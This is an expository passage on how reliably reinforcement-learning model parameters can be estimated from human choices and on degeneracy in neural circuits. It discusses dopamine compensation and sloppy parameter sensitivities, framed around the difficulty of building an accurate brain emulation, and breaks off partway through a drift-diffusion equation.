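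Suppose a person updates stored values with a learning rate of 0.1. The person also remembers the last outcome, and this memory has a weight of 0.8 when there are two pictures and 0.2 when there are six. After one win, the combined value of the winning key is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.82 with two pictures, and 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28 with six. A researcher who explained these values with the learning rule alone would report learning rates of 0.82 and 0.28. If the researcher then simulated players with those learning rates and fitted the same model to their choices, the fit could recover both rates almost perfectly, even though the person's real learning rate was 0.1 in both games.

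An emulation with poor working memory could therefore appear to have a low learning rate, and an engineer might adjust its dopamine bursts instead of fixing its working memory. Drug studies have a similar problem, because if levodopa helps people remember the last outcome, a model without working memory may overestimate the drug's effect on their learning rate.

People may also reason about a game in a way that no learning rate describes well. In Guitart-Masip, Walsh and colleagues (2023), *Anxiety associated with perceived uncontrollable stress enhances expectations of environmental volatility*, 427 people searched for a target image that won more often than the others. The target changed without warning every 20 to 30 trials. Models with a learning rate reproduced people's choices less well than a model in which the player keeps judging whether the target has changed. Such a player might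 ignore one disappointment but abandon the target after two, and a fitted learning rate would fall somewhere between these reactions.

In the better model, more anxious people seemed to expect the target to change more often, which explained why they gave up on it too readily. A researcher using only the learning rule might have concluded that anxious people learn too fast from losses. Even the better model's predictions differed slightly from people's choices around the time the target changed. Comparing models can rule out a bad one without showing that the best one is correct.

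### Whether the estimate repeats

A parameter can have good recovery and still be unstable from one session to the next. In Yamamori, Robinson and Roiser (2023), *Approach-avoidance reinforcement learning as a translational and computational model of anxiety-related avoidance*, players chose between a safe option and one that gave rewards more often but sometimes played a scream. Recovery ranged from 0.77 to 0.86. When 57 people played again at least ten days later, most parameters were fairly stable, but the punishment learning rate had a correlation of −0.45 between sessions, meaning that people with a high rate in one session tended to have a low rate in the other.

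Yamamori and colleagues suggest several reasons. Players heard fewer screams than they received rewards, so there was less data to estimate this parameter. They also set the volume themselves and may have set it differently the second time. More anxious players had seemed to learn more slowly from the screams, but this link did not hold up when the researchers fitted the model by another method.

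Researchers usually report test-retest reliability as a correlation or an intraclass correlation (ICC), where 1 is perfect and 0 means that scores from one session don't help predict scores from the next. The two main kinds of ICC measure consistency and absolute agreement. If three people have reward sensitivities of 2, 4 and 6 in one session and 4, 6 and 8 in the next, their consistency is 1 because everyone's sensitivity rose by the same amount. Their absolute agreement is only 0.67 because it counts the rise as error.

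The distinction matters because practice can change everyone's estimates. For *Improving the Reliability of the Pavlovian Go/No-Go Task for Computational Psychiatry Research* (2025), Zorowitz, Karni and colleagues had 103 people play a game up to four times over four weeks. Players learned which robots on a conveyor belt to repair by pressing a key (Go) and which to leave alone (No-Go), either to win points or to avoid losing them. Average sensitivity to reward and punishment almost tripled between the first session and the second, three days later. But people largely kept their rank order, with average correlations between sessions of 0.90 for reward sensitivity and 0.97 for punishment sensitivity.

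Every robot that needed repair had a counterpart that did not, so players who noticed this could work out some answers by elimination. They then chose more consistently, which appears in the model as higher reward sensitivity, although they probably had not come to care three times as much about points. If an engineer compared an emulation that remembered playing the game with the original person's first session, the emulation's reward sensitivity could seem three times too high.

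People's estimated parameters can also vary more between sessions than the fitting method's error would explain. Schaaf and colleagues retested 69 people on the two-armed bandit after five weeks, and another 47 on a reversal game, in which the better option keeps changing. They compared the results with those of simulated players whose parameters had not changed. The table gives the correlations between sessions, obtained with hierarchical fitting.

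| Parameter | Bandit, simulated players | Bandit, real people | Reversal game, simulated players | Reversal game, real people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse temperature | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Learning rate from gains | 0.63 | 0.22 | 0.59 | About 0 |
| Learning rate from losses | 0.86 | 0.21 | 0.83 | 0.56 |

The simulated players show the best reliability these games and this method could deliver if the model were right. The reliability for real people was well below that, although their answers to a personality questionnaire were much more stable, with correlations from 0.68 to 0.93. Their learning rates may really have changed over the five weeks. Or the people may have changed strategy, for example by learning from each outcome in one session and settling on a favourite after a few trials in the other. In that case the model was wrong for at least one session.

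Mkrtchian, Valton and Roiser (2023) reported better results in *Reliability of Decision-Making and Reinforcement Learning Computational Parameters*, which tested 50 people twice, two weeks apart. In a game with four options and changing odds, learning rates had reliabilities of 0.60 for rewards and 0.63 for punishments. In a gambling game, reliability was 0.68 for loss aversion and 0.78 for risk aversion.

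Estimates from the two-step task, which underlies most of the work on compulsion, seem to depend heavily on the analysis. Schaaf and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Brown, Chen and colleagues in which the reliability of the task's learning rates averaged between 0.40 and 0.45 but ranged from −0.20 to 0.95, depending on how the researchers cleaned the data and fitted the model. This is a reason to distrust any single estimate of the model-based weight, which measures a person's balance between planning and habit, although the figures do not show how reliable that weight is.

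In Pike and colleagues' study, the parameters' average reliability was 0.43 when the researchers fitted the two sessions separately and 0.64 when they fitted them jointly. Three of the four parameters from the reward-bias game had a reliability of zero with either method. If the average of 0.64 covers all 18 parameters, the other 15 averaged about 0.76. The overall average is therefore a poor guide to the reliability of any particular parameter.

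### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement is about wording. Mkrtchian and colleagues call a reliability between 0.6 and 0.75 good, while Schaaf and colleagues call it moderate. But the reliabilities themselves also differ, partly because of the fitting method. When Schaaf and colleagues fitted each person separately, the reliability of the inverse temperature was 0.07 in the bandit task and about zero in the reversal game. Hierarchical fitting of the same choices raised it to 0.41 in the bandit task and 0.61 in the reversal game.

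The games also differ in how much they reveal about learning. Schaaf and colleagues' bandit split 160 trials among eight pairs of pictures, so players had only 20 trials with each pair and may have stopped learning well before the end. In Mkrtchian and colleagues' game, the odds kept changing over 200 trials, so players had to keep learning.

In the gambling game, Mkrtchian and colleagues adjusted the offers to each person, which made every choice more informative. Suppose one person counts losses double and another counts them triple. Both would accept a coin flip to win £60 or lose £10, so that offer does not distinguish them. If the prize were £25, only the first would accept.

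Practice can reduce reliability by making people more alike. Reliability is the variance between people divided by the total variance, which also includes each person's variation between sessions. If the variance between people is 4 and the variance within each person is 1, reliability is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. If practice brings almost everyone close to a perfect score and the variance between people falls to 1, reliability falls to 0.5, even though each person varies no more than before.

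Something like this probably happened in the Go/No-Go game. Most players were close to a perfect score by the second session, and the average correlation between sessions was only about 0.40 for both the reward learning rate and the tendency to act when a reward is available. Zorowitz and colleagues redesigned the game with 24 robots instead of 8, each appearing only 8 to 12 times, and removed the pattern that let players work out answers by elimination. In a new group of 110 people, the two correlations rose to 0.85 and 0.71. Practice still had some effect, so the researchers suggest a full practice session before the first measurement.

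Mood may also affect a person's parameters. Schaaf and colleagues found that players in the bandit game learned more from losses when they felt stressed and less when they felt happy. The finding is tentative, since mood had no such effect in the reversal game. If the finding is right, low reliability could partly reflect real day-to-day changes in how a person learns, which a longer game would not remove.

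The studies differ in all these ways at once, as well as in the time between sessions and whether people played online or in a laboratory. Mkrtchian and colleagues point out that only a study that systematically varied such factors could show how much each one matters.

### Whether joint fitting reveals reliability or flatters it

Joint fitting extends hierarchical fitting by analysing both sessions in a single model and estimating the correlation between them directly. The table shows how much difference this made in Mkrtchian and colleagues' study.

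| Parameter | Sessions fitted separately | Sessions fitted jointly |
|---|---|---|
| Reward learning rate | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Punishment learning rate | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| Reward sensitivity | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Punishment sensitivity | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| Loss aversion | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Risk aversion | 0.78 | 0.90 |

The argument for the higher figures is that noise in the estimates lowers the measured correlation. Suppose people's real values correlate at 0.64 across two weeks, but only two thirds of the variation in each session's estimates is real. The estimates will then correlate at 0.64 × 2/3, or about 0.43. (These numbers are illustrative, chosen to match Pike and colleagues' two averages.) A joint model accounts for the uncertainty of each estimate, so it can recover the 0.64. Pike and colleagues add that the method does not produce reliability where there is none, because it still put the reliability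 of three of the reward-bias parameters at zero.

Critics suspect that joint fitting makes people look more stable than they are. Katahira, Oba and Toyama questioned in 2024 whether even ordinary hierarchical fitting improves reliability. When Schaaf and colleagues fitted simulated sessions jointly, the correlations between sessions all exceeded 0.98, although individual parameters were estimated slightly less well than with separate fitting. Schaaf and colleagues suggest that the method may inflate reliability somewhat. But their simulated players had identical parameters in both sessions, so the true correlation was 1. A better test would simulate players whose parameters change between sessions and check whether joint fitting recovers the lower correlation. In Schaaf and colleagues' real data, joint fitting made little difference to the reliability of most parameters, and that of one learning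 rate fell from 0.27 to 0.08.

Mkrtchian and colleagues warn that researchers may overestimate reliability if they extract each person's estimates for two sessions from a joint model and correlate them. The model uses data from each session to adjust the estimate for the other, so the two are bound to look alike. Zorowitz and colleagues seem to have calculated their correlations in roughly this way, which may partly explain why they are so high.

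Even accurate joint fitting does not remove the noise from a single session. In the example above, 0.64 measures how stable people are, and 0.43 measures how well an estimate from one session predicts an estimate from the next. A researcher studying whether reward sensitivity is a lasting trait needs the first figure, but the second applies to an engineer who has only one recorded session from the original person.

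Mkrtchian and colleagues also tested how well such estimates predict people's choices. In the game with four options, people's own parameters from the first session predicted their choices in the second with 42 per cent accuracy, compared with 25 per cent by chance, but the group's average parameters did about as well. In the gambling game, people's own parameters gave 68 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent by chance, and clearly did better than the group average. It seems easier to capture what is distinctive about how a person gambles than about how they learn.

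### Whether a parameter carries over to another game

If a learning rate is a property of a person, someone who learns quickly in one game should tend to learn quickly in others. Pike and colleagues found no such relationship, but they could compare only two games, and in one of them, the reward-bias game, players already knew which answer was rewarded more often and had little left to learn. Their result is therefore only weak evidence that learning rates do not carry over from one game to another.

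The evidence on inverse temperature is better. Several of the games had a parameter of this kind, which scales rewards or the differences between them. The strongest correlation, between the four doors and the slot machines, was 0.23, and it rose to 0.35 when the researchers fitted the two games jointly. Even then, the parameters shared only about 12 per cent of their variation. Some of this overlap may come from attention, since a person who clicks carelessly will have a low inverse temperature in every game.

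Pike and colleagues also tested whether the parameters fell into natural groups. Grouping them by type, such as inverse temperature or sensitivity, fitted the data from the second session no better than grouping them by game, and neither grouping fitted well.

Maria Eckstein and colleagues had already concluded in 2022 that a parameter's meaning depends on the context in which it is measured. One reason is that the best setting differs between games. Suppose a button pays on 70 per cent of presses and the odds stay fixed. A learner's stored value typically strays from the correct 0.7 by about 0.11 with a learning rate of 0.1 and by about 0.26 with a learning rate of 0.5, so the slow learner is more accurate. But if the button suddenly stops paying, the fast learner halves its stored value after one press, while the slow learner takes seven presses to do so. A sensible player would use a low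 learning rate when the odds are fixed and a higher one when they keep changing.

This adjustment does not by itself explain the weak correlations. If everyone doubled their learning rate in the changing game, the fastest learners would still be the fastest. The correlation falls only if people adjust by different amounts, or if the parameter reflects different abilities in the two games, such as working memory in one and slow learning in the other. Doya originally proposed that the brain tunes its own settings to each new situation. If he was right, an emulation could match the person's learning rate in one game and still get it wrong in the next, because it adjusts the rate incorrectly.

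### Whether parameters relate to symptoms

Pike and colleagues predicted several links with symptoms before they collected their data, and the few they found were weak. People with more anxiety and low mood had slightly lower reward sensitivity in the effort game, and people with less motivation and interest had slightly lower reward sensitivity in the reward-bias game. Both correlations were −0.10. Neither link was statistically significant when the researchers used a single standard questionnaire for depression or for pleasure. The second link almost vanished when they estimated it within the model, as one might expect for a parameter with such poor recovery.

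Other predictions failed. Apathy was not associated with lower reward sensitivity in the effort game, and anhedonia was not associated with greater effort sensitivity. The researchers tested every parameter against every symptom measure, and no association remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Those parameters included the acceptance bias, which Mehrhof and Nord had linked to apathy and anhedonia in a larger sample with a physical task.

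Noisy measurement explains only part of the weak correlation between parameters and symptoms. If a parameter has a reliability of 0.43 and a questionnaire has a reliability of 0.9, an observed correlation of 0.10 corresponds to a true correlation of 0.10/√(0.43 × 0.9), or about 0.16. That would still account for less than 3 per cent of the variance in symptoms.

The sample may be a bigger problem. Pike and colleagues did not select people for illness, so most of the variation was among people with few symptoms. If a parameter changes only once someone becomes seriously depressed, a study like this could easily miss it. The questionnaires also covered weeks or years, whereas each game lasted half an hour at most. A comparison between patients and healthy people might find larger differences, as several of the studies of compulsive disorders did.

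Comparisons between patients and controls can succeed even with unreliable measures, because noise tends to average out across a group. Suppose the two groups truly differ by half a standard deviation. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, a study needs about 63 people in each group if the parameter is perfectly reliable, and about 146 in each if its reliability is 0.43.

A researcher can recruit the extra people, but that wouldn't help an engineer trying to emulate one person. The engineer could ask that person to play the game on many different days, which would help to separate lasting traits from passing moods. The first few sessions might still have to serve as practice, and the person's learning rate in the game might differ from their learning rate in the rest of their life.

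## Different circuit settings that give the same behaviour

An emulation could make the same choices as the original person in every game and still have the wrong settings in its neurons, because different combinations of settings can produce the same behaviour. Neuroscientists call this degeneracy.

Degeneracy, in which different parts can produce the same result, differs from redundancy, which means having spare copies of one part. A car that carries a spare wheel has redundancy. A hybrid car is degenerate because it can do 50 kilometres an hour on petrol, electricity or a mixture. The difference between the parts matters once the battery runs flat, because the car can then run only on petrol.

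Degeneracy is also a different problem from having too little data. A short game may not show whether someone learns slowly or chooses carelessly, but a longer one usually will. Two degenerate circuits produce the same output, so recording that output for longer does not help. The researcher has to measure the settings directly or see how the circuits react when conditions change.

A neuron's settings include how many ion channels of each type it has. Ion channels are pores in the cell's membrane that let charged atoms such as sodium, potassium or calcium through. The conductance of a channel type measures how easily current flows through all the channels of that type together. O'Leary (2018) explains in *Homeostasis, failure of homeostasis and degenerate ion channel regulation* that the types overlap in their effects, so extra channels of one type can often make up for missing channels of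 another.

### Twenty million versions of a lobster circuit

The best-known demonstration of degeneracy uses a small circuit in the lobster's stomach, where three kinds of neuron fire bursts in a fixed order about every 1.5 seconds. *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (Prinz, Bucher and Marder, 2004) modelled this circuit with one neuron of each kind and seven synapses, the connections between neurons. The study used five versions of each of two neurons and six of the third. Each synapse had one of five or six strengths, ranging from no effect to almost complete control of the receiving neuron's voltage.

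Prinz and colleagues simulated all 20,250,000 combinations. About 4 million, or 20 per cent, produced bursts in the right order. As a stricter test, the researchers used recordings of 99 lobsters to work out the normal range for 15 measures of the rhythm, such as the length of each burst. In 452,516 model circuits, or 2.2 per cent of all combinations, all 15 measures fell within the normal range.

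These successful circuits included every possible combination of the three neurons. Six of the seven synapses could have any of the strengths tested, but the seventh, a synapse between the two neurons that follow the pacemaker, was almost always weak. Even among the 633 circuits that matched one particular rhythm to within 10 per cent on every measure, most of the synapses ranged from absent to very strong.

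However, almost 98 per cent of the combinations failed. Almost any strength can work for a synapse, but only if the other settings suit it, so an engineer could not choose each setting separately and expect the circuit to work.

It is less clear how much real circuits vary. In *Models Wagging the Dog*, Nowotny and Rabinovich question whether a database of models can settle this. Some settings also matter more than others. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* reports that, in a similar model, the rhythm survives changes to its synapses better than changes to the neurons' own channels. If the same is true of human brains, a scan that showed only the wiring would miss the more critical settings.

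### Why average settings can fail

An engineer who could not measure every neuron in a person's brain might fill the gaps with the average for each type of neuron. Golowasch, Goldman and colleagues (2002), in *Failure of Averaging in the Construction of a Conductance-Based Neuron Model*, showed that averaging can fail even when every measurement is accurate. They generated 2,000 model neurons with random conductances and selected the 164 that fired exactly one spike in each burst. A model neuron with the average conductances of those 164 fired three spikes in each burst.

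The table shows three of the 164 neurons and the average one, with conductances in millisiemens per square centimetre.

| Model neuron | Sodium conductance | Potassium conductance (one type) | Spikes per burst |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 400 | 20 | 1 |
| Second | 50 | 20 | 1 |
| Third | 50 | 100 | 1 |
| Average of all 164 | 283 | 38 | 3 |

A neuron needs enough sodium conductance to start a second spike and enough potassium conductance to recover from the first. A neuron short of either fires only once. The one-spike neurons therefore form an L along the axes of a graph of sodium against potassium conductance, and their average falls outside the L. Golowasch and colleagues built 500 more model neurons with conductances within about one standard deviation of the average, and only 28 per cent fired a single spike.

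Averaging worked for the neurons that fired two or more spikes per burst, but real neurons vary enough to make it risky. In one type of crab neuron, three potassium conductances each varied three- or fourfold between animals.

The same problem can affect the parameters of the learning model. In the earlier pair who choose alike, one person has a reward sensitivity of 5 and an inverse temperature of 1, and the other has the two values swapped. If one button pays 0.2 points more than the other on average, both people choose it 73 per cent of the time. Averaging their parameters gives 3 for each, with a product of 9 instead of 5. An emulation with these average settings would choose the better button 86 per cent of the time, more consistently than either person.

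Choosing each conductance at random from its normal range would not solve the problem, since it could combine the first neuron's sodium conductance with the third neuron's potassium conductance. Golowasch and colleagues recommend measuring several conductances in the same cell. An engineer could then copy a complete set from one real neuron. The emulated neuron should work, although it might not behave like the one it replaced.

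### A feedback rule that repairs and damages

Neurons constantly replace their ion channels, yet most keep firing in much the same way for years. They do this partly through homeostatic compensation, in which a cell adjusts its own properties to keep its activity near a target. O’Leary, Williams and colleagues (2014), in *Cell types, network homeostasis and pathological compensation*, modelled this with a feedback rule based on calcium. Calcium enters a neuron when it fires, so the average level of calcium gives a rough measure of how active the neuron has been. In simplified form, the rule is

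g ← g + k(target − calcium)

Here g is the conductance of one type of channel, and k sets how strongly that type responds when calcium is off target. If the neuron is too quiet, calcium stays below the target and the neuron makes more channels of every type. If the neuron is too active, it makes fewer. Because every type responds to the same shortfall, a conductance with a k of 3 grows three times as much as one with a k of 1. Different sets of k values therefore produce different kinds of neuron.

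The rule often works well. O'Leary and colleagues used it to grow 507 model stomach circuits from random starting conductances, and 99.6 per cent developed a stable rhythm. They then added a current that silenced the pacemaker neuron and stopped the rhythm in nearly all of them. As the conductances adjusted, 93.5 per cent recovered, even though each neuron responded only to its own calcium.

The results were less predictable when the researchers deleted a type of channel altogether. The table shows four of these simulations.

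| Normal activity | Deleted channel | Immediate effect | After compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bursts | Ih, which opens when the voltage is low | Silence | Bursts return |
| Bursts | Transient calcium | Silence | Steady firing, no bursts |
| Steady firing | Slow calcium | Slight change in firing rate | Normal firing |
| Steady firing | Transient calcium | Faster firing | Silence |

Average calcium returned to its target in every case, but the rule still failed in the second and fourth because the deletion had changed the relationship between calcium and firing. The old target now corresponded to the wrong firing pattern.

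An example based on a thought experiment by O'Leary shows how compensation can do harm. Suppose a neuron's calcium equals the sum of two conductances, A and B, and a rule raises both equally whenever calcium falls below its target of 8. Both conductances start at 4, and the neuron works only while A is between 2.5 and 4.5. Halving A stops the neuron working and lowers calcium to 6. The rule adds 1 to each conductance, and the neuron recovers with A at 3 and B at 5. Halving B instead also lowers calcium to 6, but the neuron keeps working. The rule again adds 1 to each conductance, which raises A to 5 and makes the neuron fail, so a test done immediately after B was halved would have found nothing wrong.

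Real neurons may compensate for more than changes in activity. *Dual separable feedback systems govern firing rate homeostasis* reports evidence from flies for a second feedback system that responds to the loss of a particular channel. But compensation sometimes fails in animals. O'Leary describes a severe form of epilepsy caused by a defect in one type of sodium channel. In animal models, neurons make more of a related sodium channel, yet not enough to make up for the loss.

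### The same at rest, different under a neuromodulator

Two circuits that behave alike in one condition may behave differently in another. *Neuromodulation of Circuits with Variable Parameters* (Marder, O'Leary and Shruti, 2014) points out that a neuromodulator's effect can depend heavily on the state of the circuit it acts on. The paper calls it an open question how neuromodulators can have reliable effects when circuits differ so much between animals.

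In the OpAL model of dopamine gain, suppose a person has a Go strength of 2 and a NoGo strength of 1 for placing a bet, while their emulation has strengths of 4 and 3. The table shows how often each would bet if the inverse temperature is 1 and not betting is worth 0.

| Dopamine gain (ρ) | Original person | Emulation |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 38% | 8% |
| 0 | 73% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 92% | 99% |

At a gain of 0, no number of bets would reveal the error. It would appear only when dopamine changed, as it might when the emulation was excited or took a simulated drug.

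Experiments on real neurons support the idea that different circuit settings can produce the same behaviour. *Reciprocally inhibitory circuits operating with distinct mechanisms are differently robust to perturbation and modulation* describes pairs of neurons connected by computer so that they inhibited each other and took turns firing. The pairs could alternate through different mechanisms, and circuits that looked similar reacted differently to warming and to a current that neuromodulators normally switch on. In one kind of circuit, heat stopped the alternation and the current restored it in all four preparations tested. *The Consistency of Gastropod Identified Neurons Distinguishes Intra-Individual Plasticity From Inter-Individual Variability* reports that serotonin's effect on one synapse in a sea slug's swimming circuit differs from animal to animal.

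Neuromodulators can also make neurons behave more alike. *Neuromodulation Reduces Interindividual Variability of Neuronal Output* (Schneider, Itani and colleagues, 2022) reports that the responses of the same identified neuron varied less between crabs under high concentrations of two neuropeptides, a class of neuromodulator. A test of an emulation under strong neuromodulation could therefore miss an error that a test at rest would reveal.

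How an emulation represents dopamine may also matter. *Dimensionality reduction of neuronal degeneracy reveals two interfering physiological mechanisms* concludes that no simple rule acting directly on ion channels, such as changing certain conductances by fixed amounts, can reliably affect neurons whose conductances vary widely. In simulations that included a model dopamine neuron, reliable control required an indirect rule that worked through a messenger chemical inside the cell. An emulation that left out this chemistry might need almost perfectly accurate conductances to respond to dopamine correctly.

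Testing a circuit under several conditions would at least rule out more of the wrong settings. Prinz and colleagues suggest that fewer of their model circuits might pass if each circuit also had to work properly under a range of neuromodulators.

### Compensation for lost dopamine

People with Parkinson's disease seem to lose much of their dopamine before movement symptoms appear. Estimates of how much they have lost by then vary widely, partly because they measure different things. *Dual Roles of Microglia in the Basal Ganglia in Parkinson’s Disease* reports a loss of 50 to 60 per cent of the dopamine neurons in the substantia nigra, a midbrain region that supplies the striatum, and 70 to 80 per cent of the dopamine in the striatum. *Identification of genetic variants associated with dopaminergic compensatory mechanisms* puts the loss of neurons at 70 to 80 per cent, while *Dopamine Transporter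 Imaging, Current Status of a Potential Biomarker* puts it at about 30 per cent.

Many researchers infer that the brain compensates for the early loss of dopamine neurons in Parkinson's disease. According to *Nigrostriatal dopaminergic vulnerability in Parkinson’s disease*, the surviving neurons may make and release more dopamine and take it back up more slowly, and D2 receptors may also change. The paper adds that this compensation might damage the remaining neurons.

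Another proposal, passive stabilisation, needs no feedback rule. Suppose 60 per cent of the dopamine fibres in a region die. Together, the surviving fibres release 40 per cent as much dopamine as before, but they also clear it at 40 per cent of the normal rate, so the average concentration stays the same. But a pause in firing that used to halve the concentration would now reduce it by only about a quarter. (These figures are illustrative and assume that dopamine is evenly mixed across the region.) If people learn from disappointments through such dips, someone with a normal average level of dopamine could still learn too little from bad outcomes.

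Brain scans provide some direct evidence of compensation in people. *Roles of molecular neuroimaging techniques in Parkinsonism* describes scans of people who carry a gene variant linked to Parkinson's disease but have no symptoms. The scans suggest that their neurons make dopamine more actively and have fewer of the transporters that remove it.

But late symptoms do not prove that the brain compensates. *Levodopa treatment* notes that people may have more dopamine in the striatum than most other animals do, so some of it may be unnecessary for movement and might help only with functions such as cognitive or emotional learning. The location of any compensation is also uncertain. In rats with a gradual loss of dopamine neurons, *Preservation of Extracellular and Tissue Dopamine During Tyrosine Hydroxylase Loss* found signs of compensation in the substantia nigra but none in the striatum. *How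 compensation breaks down in Parkinson's disease* (Navntoft and Dreyer, 2016) describes the precise mechanisms as elusive, and its simulations suggest that dopamine signalling can fail in different ways at different stages of the disease.

It matters which explanation is right when checking an emulation. If neurons compensate, an emulation without their compensation rules might show symptoms after a much smaller loss than a real brain would. If the brain simply has more dopamine than movement requires, an emulation could lack much of it and still walk and talk normally, but learn poorly from rewards. Even the most sensitive tests of forepaw movement in rats detect a problem only when dopamine falls below half its normal level. Movement tests are therefore a poor way to check the dopamine that supports motivation.

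### Running an emulation with and without compensation

Many errors in an emulation's settings may do no harm. O'Leary describes a large genetic study in which healthy people, as well as people with epilepsy, had damaging mutations in ion channel genes, and some healthy people had several. But individually harmless errors can cause harm in combination. O'Leary also describes an experiment in which changing either the sodium or the potassium conductance of a nerve left its response normal, but changing both made it hyperexcitable. An engineer who tested an emulation's errors one at a time could therefore wrongly conclude that all of them were safe.

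An emulation with fixed conductances and no compensation rules would not lose its channels. But its synapses would have to change as it learned, and nothing would bring a neuron's activity back to normal if those changes made it fire too much or too little. So the emulation's behaviour could drift from the original person's even if it had started with perfect settings.

Adding the rules would mean getting more settings right, including the calcium target and a k for every type of channel. O'Leary and colleagues found that k values that could grow a bursting neuron were poor at preserving its timing. After they added a disruptive current, the time between the starts of successive bursts became 47 per cent longer. They tried 38,400 other sets of values before finding one that kept the interval within 5 per cent of normal. In that set, three of the channel types responded in the opposite direction.

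Drift is possible even with compensation. *Gating of homeostatic regulation of intrinsic excitability produces cryptic long-term storage of prior perturbations* describes a model neuron with three calcium sensors whose activity seemed to reach its target within five minutes. But its conductances kept changing, because many combinations gave similar activity and no mechanism kept the neuron at one of them. By the fiftieth minute, it had switched from bursting to steady firing.

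Compensation could also interfere with repairs. If an engineer increased one conductance to correct an emulation's behaviour, the neuron might respond to the extra activity by reducing other conductances, and the original problem could return or a new one appear. The engineer would have to retest the emulation after these slow adjustments finished, at several levels of dopamine and serotonin.

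## From fitted parameters to the settings of an emulation

A detailed emulation's learning rate results from how its neurons, synapses, receptors and the proteins that remove dopamine work together. An engineer who found that the emulation learned too slowly would therefore have no learning-rate setting to turn up. The engineer could measure the rate only as researchers measure a person's, by having the emulation play a game and fitting a model to its choices.

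### The physical causes of a learning rate

In the brain, many synapses from the cortex to the striatum probably store the value of the blue button together. When a press turns out better than expected, a burst of dopamine strengthens the synapses that were recently active. How much one reward changes the stored value depends on at least five things: how much dopamine the burst releases, how many dopamine receptors the striatal neurons have, how quickly transporter proteins take the dopamine back up, how long a synapse can still change after it has been active, and how many synapses change together.

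Suppose a person's learning rate is half the normal value. Their dopamine neurons might release half the usual amount of dopamine in each burst, or the person might have half the usual number of receptors or synapses. Or all three might be about 20 per cent low, since 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 is about 0.51. Each fault needs a different repair, but the person's choices in the game could look the same.

### Two errors that hide each other

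A toy model shows how hard such faults can be to find. It leaves out almost everything about real synapses, and all its figures are illustrative. In the model,

steady effect = release × receptor sensitivity ÷ uptake

If all three settings are 1 in the original person, the steady effect is 1. An emulation whose uptake is 20 per cent too low has a steady effect of 1 ÷ 0.8, or 1.25. If its release is also 20 per cent too low, the effect is 0.8 ÷ 0.8, which is 1 again, so an engineer who checked only the average effect of dopamine would miss both errors.

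But slow uptake also makes each pulse of dopamine last longer, and low release does not correct that. If a pulse in the person takes 0.4 seconds to fall to 37 per cent of its peak, the emulation's pulse takes 0.5 seconds, 25 per cent longer. The emulation's pulse also starts 20 per cent lower.

Whether this matters depends on how long synapses respond to a dopamine pulse. If they respond only to the first 0.4 seconds, the emulation learns about 13 per cent less from each reward than the person did. If they respond for 2 seconds, it learns only about 1 per cent less. But a second after the burst, the emulation has 32 per cent more dopamine left than the person would, so it might give too much credit to whatever it did just after the reward.

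### Combinations of settings that matter

The next table is a Jacobian, which shows how much each outcome in the toy model changes when one setting rises by 1 per cent. The learning rate column assumes the 0.4-second window.

| Setting raised by 1% | Steady effect | Pulse duration | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dopamine release | +1% | 0 | +1% |
| Receptor sensitivity | +1% | 0 | +1% |
| Uptake speed | −1% | −1% | −0.4% |
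| Time window | 0 | 0 | +0.6% |
| Number of synapses | 0 | 0 | +1% |

The engineer can estimate the combined effect of small errors by adding up the rows. If release is 1 per cent too high and receptor sensitivity is 1 per cent too low, every column adds up to zero, so the errors hardly matter. If release and receptor sensitivity are both 1 per cent too high and uptake is 1 per cent too low, the steady effect is 3 per cent too high. The harm done by errors of a given size therefore depends on which settings they affect and in which direction.

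Models with many parameters often behave like this. In 2007, Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues examined 17 published models, with between about ten and more than 200 parameters, in *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models*. They call a combination of parameter changes stiff if it alters a model's behaviour a lot and sloppy if it barely does. In all but one of the models, the parameters could move over a thousand times as far along the sloppiest combination as along the stiffest before behaviour changed by the same amount.

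Most errors in an emulation's parameters might fall in harmless directions, but an engineer could not simply measure a few important parameters and guess the rest. The stiff combinations usually involved many parameters at once, and there was no clear boundary between combinations that mattered and those that did not.

Gutenkunst and colleagues examined a 48-parameter model of how cells respond to growth factors. Earlier researchers had fitted it to 68 data points from 14 experiments. The fit left every parameter uncertain by a factor of more than 50, yet the fitted model made precise predictions of how the cells would behave under new conditions, and experiments confirmed some of them. The fit had constrained the stiff combinations of parameters but not the sloppy ones.

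Measuring each parameter directly worked much less well. For one prediction, all 24 relevant parameters had to be correct to within about 25 per cent. Even if 23 were precise, the prediction was useless when the remaining one could lie anywhere in a thousandfold range. This was true for about 18 of the 24 parameters.

A brain scan resembles the direct measurements, because nothing makes its errors cancel. An engineer would therefore do better to also fit the emulation to recordings of the person's brain and behaviour. However, the 17 models covered processes such as metabolism and the daily clock, not brain circuits. Which combinations are sloppy also depends on the data. A combination of errors that has no effect on an hour's conversation could greatly change how hard the emulation works for a distant goal.

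### From receptors to decisions

A few studies have connected physical settings to the parameters of a behavioural model. In *Effects of Altered Excitation-Inhibition Balance on Decision Making* (2022), Lam, Borduqui and colleagues simulated a network of 2,000 neurons for deciding whether a cloud of dots was drifting left or right. The network had two groups of 240 neurons, one for each direction. The neurons in each group excited one another and suppressed the other group through inhibitory neurons. The first group to reach 15 spikes a second determined the choice, and if neither did, the choice was random.

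The researchers then weakened the NMDA receptors, which help neurons to keep exciting one another. A 3 per cent cut on the inhibitory neurons made the circuit impulsive, deciding quickly on too little evidence. A 2 per cent cut on the excitatory neurons made it indecisive, and sometimes neither group won. Both cuts reduced accuracy by about the same amount, but cutting both in proportion barely changed it. The balance between excitation and inhibition was therefore stiff and their overall strength was sloppy, at least for small changes. Larger cuts to both can impair decisions.

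To tell the impulsive circuit from the indecisive one, Lam and colleagues looked at when evidence had the most influence. They described both circuits with a drift-diffusion model, in which a running total of evidence, x, changes until it reaches a limit:

dx = μc dt + σ dW + λx dt

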